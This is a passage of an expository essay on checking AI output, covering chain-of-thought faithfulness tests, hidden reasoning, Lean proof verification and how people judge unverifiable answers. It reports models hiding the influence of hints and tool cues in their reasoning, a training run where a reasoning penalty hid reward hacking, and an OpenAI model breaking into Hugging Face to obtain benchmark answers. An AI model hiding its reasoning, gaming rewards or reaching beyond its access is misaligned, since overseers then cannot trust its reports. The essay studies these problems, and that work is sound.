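To detect that kind of influence, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the percentage of these traces that acknowledge it.

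Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two early reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends the test to 12 models with public weights, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

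The result depends heavily on the hint and on what counts as acknowledging it. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In one, another model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
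| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but in the judge's view only about half treat the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the test used to measure it.

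Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Models switched to the wrong option 186 times when it was moved to first place with no verbal hint. If such unrelated switches were equally common after the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 changed answers. A faithful trace would not cite a hint that had no effect, so the 35.5% figure may be too low.

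### Contradictions without a hint

A model that omits a planted hint from its reasoning might still be faithful on ordinary questions, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers to such questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered, almost every time, that the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, because the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

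A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.5% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. These low rates are compatible with the hint tests, because this method detects a bias only if it is strong enough to produce opposite errors, and most ordinary questions contain nothing as likely to sway a model's answer as a leaked answer key.

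Differences in recall can't explain all of the unfaithful pairs. Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which it then reports honestly. But among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed a switch of argument with no change in the facts.

More thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly worse. It answered "unknown" at least once on 27% of the questions with a small thinking budget, but on only 6.5% with a large one. On some of the others, it invented reasons to say yes or no. This matches what Kirichenko and colleagues saw when they let a model reason for longer about problems with missing information.

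Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for casting doubt on answers than for confirming them. A reader who spots a bogus claim of "careful examination" in a trace has good reason to reject the proof. Finding no fault in the trace for a drug recommendation is less informative, because the trace could omit an advertisement that influenced the model.

### What newer models leave out

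The models that Chen and Arcuschin tested are now old. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They chose questions of judgement, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added cues indicating the user's views. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

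They then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge model gave higher rates for every model, but the pattern was the same.

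The share of all answers that follow a cue with no record of it in the written reasoning is the share that follow the cue multiplied by the fraction of those with no record. If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those cases, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the cue with no record.

In some of these cases, the model may not have mentioned the cue because it didn't affect the answer. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on how it was delivered. Because every scenario came with cues for both sides, a model that always took the same side would also follow the cue half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but some answers probably still matched the cue by coincidence. If cues from tools also influence models less, such coincidences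 would be more common with those cues and would exaggerate the gap. Still, the gap was in the same direction in all 15 models, and it matters for agents because they get much of their information from tools.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make traces less faithful. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Traces often reveal such shortcuts, so a developer might be tempted to penalise any trace that mentions one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

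According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the traces did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start and we take the 26% rise at face value, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. So the 61% fall mostly reflects the model writing less about hacking, and very little of it reflects less hacking or fewer hacks being mentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.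 The run was small and not part of any released model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A rule that judged models by how their reasoning reads would encourage developers to do deliberately what Google did by accident. If a regulator refused to approve models whose traces showed cheating or bias, the easiest way to comply would be to train against such traces. A developer could even do this unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a model had the cleanest traces. The regulator would then know less about the models, even though their traces looked better. The regulator would do better to test behaviour, using planted hints, reversed questions and checks on finished programs, and to ask whether any training pressure reached the traces. Google now avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

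Training on traces can backfire, but it can also help. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% by training models to mention what influenced them. Researchers can tell a faithful trace from one that only looks faithful when they have planted the influence themselves, but they usually can't on ordinary questions.

### Summaries and unwritten steps

Most people who use the leading models never see the full reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. Google once showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning, and developers used it to find where the model had made a mistake. They objected when Google removed it, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging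 blind*. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, someone replying on Google's behalf promised better summaries and conceded that raw reasoning might one day become "a critical requirement" of all AI systems. Asking the model for its reasoning may not help. In a test from *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 gave its answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items, which none of the other models did.

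Young's results suggest how much a reader can miss without seeing the trace. A rough word search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer may leave out nearly everything except the result. A summary of the trace could keep the hint or drop it, so the reader has to trust the summary as well as the trace. One argument for hiding traces from customers is that developers then have less reason to train models to produce traces that look good. A company could still show the traces to auditors.

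Models may also write down less of their reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI confirms this but says it was not intentional. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, as summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with recurrent depth generally runs its calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more work without writing anything. OpenAI disputes the report and denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer.

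Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning is "an even bigger deal" than a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor.

A shorter trace can be as faithful as a longer one, or more so. In Young's tests, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9% of the hints that changed its answers, while OLMo-3-7B wrote 3,818 tokens and acknowledged 56.9%. However, readers can't check whether a step is sound if the model didn't write it down.

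### What an audit trail can establish

Marchal and colleagues propose that an epistemic agent should present its claims in a way that lets others prove them wrong. On request, it would provide an audit trail listing its evidence, the tools it used, its criteria for vetting sources, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They also want the agent to describe its reasoning faithfully, though they accept that current traces fall short of this. Most of the audit trail would still be useful without a faithful description of the reasoning.

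Suppose an agent recommends drug A over drug B. The software that runs the agent can log every page it opens and every tool it calls, so this part of the record need not depend on the model's account. A doctor can read the cited trials to see whether they favour drug A. If the agent claims to have excluded trials with fewer than 100 patients, the doctor can check that too. The log could also be used to detect the invented tools that Yin and colleagues found, because a time that supposedly came from a clock function would have no matching entry.

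If an agent states what would defeat its claim, a tester can use that condition to check either the claim or the agent. For example, an agent might say that 8,051 is prime unless a number from 2 to 89 divides it. Since 83 does, 8,051 is not prime. An agent might also say that it would not recommend drug A to someone with kidney disease. A tester can add kidney disease to the patient's record and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends drug A, its statement was false, however convincing its reasoning trace.

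An agent's account of how much weight it gave each input is the hardest part to trust, because it could be as unfaithful as its reasoning trace. But a tester can measure the weights. Marchal and colleagues mention Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could arrive. Suppose the agent is 50% confident in drug A with no documents, 70% with a clinical trial, 60% with an advertisement and 90% with both. The trial adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The advertisement adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. If the agent claimed to have ignored the advertisement, the tester would know this was false without reading its reasoning.

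The computation needed for exact values grows quickly, since 20 documents have more than a million possible combinations. Removing one suspicious document at a time takes much less computation and would often be enough. Here, removing the advertisement lowers confidence from 90% to 70%. This test is especially useful for material from tools. Gema and colleagues found that traces were less likely to record the influence of such material, but the agent's software can log all the material itself.

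A trail doesn't record what a model learned in training or any trials that the agent never looked for, although the list of its searches gives a critic a place to start looking for them. When a question depends partly on values, as the resettlement vote does, it may be hard to name conditions that would settle it. Checking the trail for a recommendation that cites a dozen trials could also take longer than asking a specialist.

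## When checking costs more than answering

How much work it takes to check an answer depends more on the kind of answer than on how hard it was to find.

| Who or what can check it | Example | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone, at once | The factors of a number, a counterexample | Some arithmetic |
| A program | A proof in a formal language, software with tests | Computing time, once someone has written the formal proof or the tests |
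| A few experts | A literature review, a long proof in ordinary prose | Days to years of their time |
| Later events | A forecast | Waiting |

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a map is reversible near every point, meaning that no two nearby inputs give the same output, it must be reversible as a whole. The counterexample, a map in three variables, is reversible near every point but sends three different inputs to (−1/4, 0, 0).

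A reader can check part of the result in one line. The last of the map's three formulas is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃. At the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) every term is zero. The other two formulas take a little longer. To confirm that the map is reversible near every point, a reader calculates a determinant, which is −2 everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. (Tao puts the number at 1,299, but the formula in the post gives 1,329, a harmless slip.) Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the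 program Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

A long proof in prose can take years to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, the repaired proof ran to more than 500 pages, and it was not formally checked until November 2026.

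Forecasts are hard to check even after the event. If a model puts the chance of a recession next year at 30%, neither outcome shows that it was wrong. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the model's probabilities are reliable, and by then people have acted on most of them.

### A model of checking capacity

Suppose a field produces N claims a week, a share e of them false, and its experts can check C of them. If the experts pick claims at random and never make a mistake, the number of false claims that get through each week is

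e × (N − C).

If experts have time to check 100 claims and receive 100, of which 10% are false, no false claims get through. If AI then raises the volume to 1,000 claims and cuts the error rate to 2%, but the experts can still check only 100, they catch two of the 20 false claims on average and 18 get through. The record is now worse, at least in the sense that it used to contain no false claims, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

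The field also now accepts 980 true claims a week instead of 90, and only 1.8% of the claims it accepts are false. That may be a good trade for a reader who looks up one claim, but it is a worse one where claims build on each other. A result that depends on 20 accepted claims has about a 30% chance of depending on at least one false claim.

The assumptions are too simple, and changing them changes the answer a good deal. All the figures below are invented, like those above.

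| Claims a week | How the checking works | False claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 10% false | Experts check everything perfectly | 0 |
| 100, 10% false | Experts check everything but miss a fifth of the errors | 2 |
| 1,000, 2% false | Experts check 100 at random | 18 |
| 1,000, 2% false | Experts take a quick look at all 1,000 and catch 30% of the errors | 14 |
| 1,000, 2% false | Experts check the 100 least confident claims, which contain half the errors | 10 |
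| 1,000, 2% false | An AI system screens everything and experts check what it flags | 2 |

A quick look at every claim is better than a thorough check of a random tenth as long as the quick look catches more than a tenth of the errors, although hurried readers will also reject some true claims. Checking the claims the model is least confident about works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The experts might instead check the claims that the most other work depends on. About 18 errors would still remain, but they would do less damage.

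In the last row, the AI system flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The experts have time to check all 67 flagged claims, of which 18 are false and 49 are true. This is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on the 90% detection rate. An AI checker may well miss the same errors as the model that made them, and if it caught only 30% of the false claims, it would miss 14.

In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) calls the basic problem "epistemic inflation", an oversupply of claims relative to the capacity to verify them, which here means N/C rising from 1 to 10. Singh adds two mechanisms, "validation fatigue", in which overloaded checkers get worse, and "recursive drift", in which AI systems are fed synthetic material and move away from the facts. Under random checking, fatigue matters very little. If tired experts miss half the errors they see, 19 false claims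 get through instead of 18, because the experts see only 2 of the 20. If an AI screens the claims first, the experts see 18 of the 20, and the same fatigue raises the number that get through from 2 to 11.

Singh's paper proposes signals to measure and thresholds for declaring that a field's validation has collapsed, but it analyses no data. The volume of papers does seem to be rising. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up more than a quarter from the year before. But an oversupply of claims is harmless if few enough are false. In the example, fewer than one false claim a week would get through at an error rate of 0.1%. The capacity to check claims can also grow, as it has in mathematics.

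### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Lean is the most widely used one in recent AI work. A person or a model first writes the definitions and the statement to prove in Lean's language, then writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof down into very basic steps, and a small core program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and what has come before. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasively it is written.

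If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel has no bugs and the proof has no gaps. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add their own axioms, but both are easy to search for. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs, which a model found using about $2,000 of tokens in total. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files contain no "sorry" and use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that anyone can re-check them with a second, independent kernel.

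The kernel can't establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone defines a prime as an odd number that 3, 5 and 7 do not divide. The number 8,051 fits this definition, so Lean will accept a proof that 8,051 is "prime". Real mistakes are less obvious. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and an author who forgets this may prove something slightly different from the intended theorem. As noze points out, Lean doesn't flag a mistake in the translation. The resulting theorem is true but isn't the intended one, and only a reader will notice.

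However, that reader has much less to read. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page paper showing that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. If every claim in the model above came with a formal proof, and an expert could check ten statements in the time it takes to check one argument, capacity would rise from 100 to 1,000 and every claim could be checked. Statements that need pages of new definitions would take longer to check.

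### Hundreds of results at once

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI, a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. That works for one result, but on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

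Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. (Quanta Magazine gives about a third, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding formal proofs after the release.) The other results are supported only by their papers, and Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these papers "could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues reasonably regard repairs as normal in research mathematics, but those 17 out of 372 are only the ones found in four days, when hardly anyone could have read most of the papers.

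Checking the results could take far longer than producing them did. At three hours each, all 372 took about 1,100 hours of computing, or less than seven weeks. If two referees each spent a month on each of the roughly 216 results without a formal proof, the refereeing would take 36 person-years. The month is a guess, but even a quarter of it would mean nine person-years. Some of the papers also build on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's solution depends on two other new results from the same release, and neither had outside confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote. Nor had anyone confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

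A later release shows how quickly the mechanical part of checking can go. The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October, and a Lean version confirmed the proof was correct the next day. When OpenAI published both on 26 October, the work of understanding the proof had barely started. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to work out what the results mean.

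### Checking gets cheaper too

AI is also doing more of the formalising. Until recently this was slow work for specialists, and early attempts to automate it went badly. For example, a Meta paper from May 2026 claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November the same job took 30 hours.

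The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and which, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. So the same tools that flood referees with new proofs can also help correct the old literature. The errors also show that the model slightly overstates the reliability of human referees when it assumes a starting point of zero errors.

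The same has happened in software. Tests show only that a program works on the inputs someone tried, whereas a formal proof can cover every input. People once spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

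The comparison makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because the seL4 proof covers everything the system is meant to do, while the new proofs cover particular properties. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but those programs could still give wrong results. As with Lean's theorems, a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and someone has to decide whether that is the property users care about. Even so, nobody would have paid to check 123 libraries at the old price.

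### Proofs that nobody can survey

Nobody will ever read 13 million lines of formal proof. Philosophers took up a milder version of this problem after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof reduced the question to nearly 1,500 configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had until then expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read it through and see that it was right. No one could do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so anyone who accepts the theorem relies partly on the empirical belief that a particular machine worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who called it a theorem had changed what they meant by proof.

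Tymoczko also imagined Martian mathematicians who have among them a genius called Simon. The others can follow Simon's early proofs, but later ones are too long, so Simon just vouches for the results, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason in Martian papers. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and differs only in how good the evidence is that the source can be trusted.

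Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability helps people check a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, using a computer changes how mathematicians check proofs without changing the concept of proof. This seems the better description of Lean. Accepting a theorem because a model produced it is much like taking Simon's word, but Lean's kernel is a small, public program that anyone can inspect and rerun, so nobody needs to trust the model. Without a formal proof or experts who read the paper, people have only the model's output to rely on.

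Paul Humphreys called the wider problem epistemic opacity. *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter to whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque if people, by their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps too fast for anyone to follow, and the description fits the calculations inside a language model at least as well.

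Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) gives the reliabilist reply that an opaque process can still justify belief if people have good evidence that it is reliable. That evidence includes tests against known results, checks that the output stays stable when the assumptions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

This answer is convincing for a proof checker, but it has a selection problem when applied to a model whose claims have no other check. People can record the model's successes only on claims they were able to check, and those may be easier than, or just different from, the claims they want to rely on.

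### Is a correct proof enough?

None of this helps anyone see why a theorem is true. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, read one of OpenAI's proofs in that field and wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding." He complains that the proof covers routine preparation at length, then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as though it were obvious.

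A few weeks before that release, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including himself. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone usually solved a famous problem with a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and passed on until it reached textbooks and students. The medallists fear that if companies announce solutions in bulk and in a hurry, nobody will do that work, earlier authors will go without credit, and students will lose the problems they used to learn on. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within a week. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026),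 which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action in June.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doubts that understanding is everyone's goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding to solve problems. Gowers does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

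Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully understood, so verified machine proofs simply add to their tools. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but finds it odd for mathematicians to say so now, after decades of hiring and promoting people for the number of papers they publish. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) objects that the declaration offers no argument for its claim that the people in control of the technology will largely decide whether it helps or harms the field. But Cowen shares some of the unease, and expects fewer economists to internalize their discipline's ways of thinking once they can get the right answer from a machine.

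Nguyen is right about undigested theorems, but the mathematicians who used them could usually assume that somebody had understood each part. A result that no person understands at all is something newer. Doğan's point explains how the field got here, but if anything it strengthens the medallists' worry, because institutions that count papers will reward whoever generates the most. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a practical reason to want people to understand these results. If the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Aaronson concedes that people could also leave that to AI.

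So the capacity to understand results is also limited, and a Lean proof does not raise it. Understanding can come quickly when the right person is interested. Tao's post on the Jacobian counterexample appeared the day after the announcement. It derives the map from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, though Tao says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one step works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different route and explains which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients. The formula received a great deal of expert attention even though it fits on three lines. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on its major results, but most of the 372 will probably have to wait.

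### Work with no mechanical check

Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. No program can confirm that a literature review gives each study its proper weight, or that a research plan is worth carrying out. Even in mathematics, a specialist has to check a proof written in prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

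*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores overstate what models can do at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work that is harder to grade, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of each other, which took more effort than running an ordinary benchmark.

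*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

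These are the tasks of a single organisation, and the results are improving quickly, with the best average reaching 65% in October. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, models do far better in mathematics, where the same generation was proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. This is probably partly because developers can train a model most easily where a program can mark its answers. If so, models will keep improving fastest on work that people can already check easily, and their mistakes will be concentrated in work that is harder to check.

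Solutions to the capacity problem are also weaker here. Requiring people to check AI output doesn't create more experts who can do the checking. Software can confirm that a literature review's references exist and that its sums are correct, which leaves experts more time for the judgements, but those judgements are most of the work. An AI screen would need to recognise good work, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

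## How people judge answers they cannot check

Someone who can't check a literature review or a drug recommendation still has to decide whether to believe it. They mostly go by whether it is fluent, long and detailed, and whether it looks as if a lot of work went into it. These are sensible ways to judge a human author. A person who writes ten consistent pages on kidney disease, with doses and exceptions, has probably studied it, because bluffing for that long is hard.

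A cue is useful only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong).

Suppose that half of all reports on a subject are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones are detailed but only 20% of the unsound ones. The ratio is 4, so a detailed report has an 80% chance of being sound. If a model writes 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones in the same detailed style, the ratio is 1 and the detail tells the reader nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

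Fluency and long traces are weak evidence that a reasoning model's answer is right, because these models are fluent on any subject and produce long traces for wrong answers too. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that wrote an average of over 15,000 tokens per mathematics question, which would take about 45 minutes to read. Such a trace, with its false starts and repeated checks, looks like hard work even if the model has made up a missing fact. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

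A friendly manner also makes false answers more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people each asked a chatbot a health question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

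People do not reliably end up believing the truth when a model argues with them at length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had leading models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models argued for or against the theory, with permission to lie, and could shift average belief substantially in either direction. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the harm. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

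### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reader who can't judge an answer could also say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when they have an AI to ask. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

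In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with AI answers recorded in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

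| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Advice on request, payment rule repeated at each question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

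Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right across the three experiments, and people without it got 27.5%. In the only experiment that measured confidence, it rose with AI from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

The most worrying result is that people gave roughly 18 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Some people must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the AI supplied, because using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge would not have reduced the number of correct answers.

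Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain why people said "I don't know" less often when they had an AI's answer, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions this AI fails on, so it was reasonable for anyone who had found chatbots usually right about facts to rely on it. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one (what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*). The experiments therefore show how an available answer affects people when it is wrong. They don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use, or whether an accurate AI would reduce "I don't know" responses as much, though that reduction would mostly be an improvement.

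The payments follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a threshold of 50%, so it pays to answer only when you are more than 50% sure. People with AI reported an average confidence of 74. If we read that as a probability, they were right to answer given what they believed, and their mistake was overconfidence. They lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, so people guess too much even without AI.

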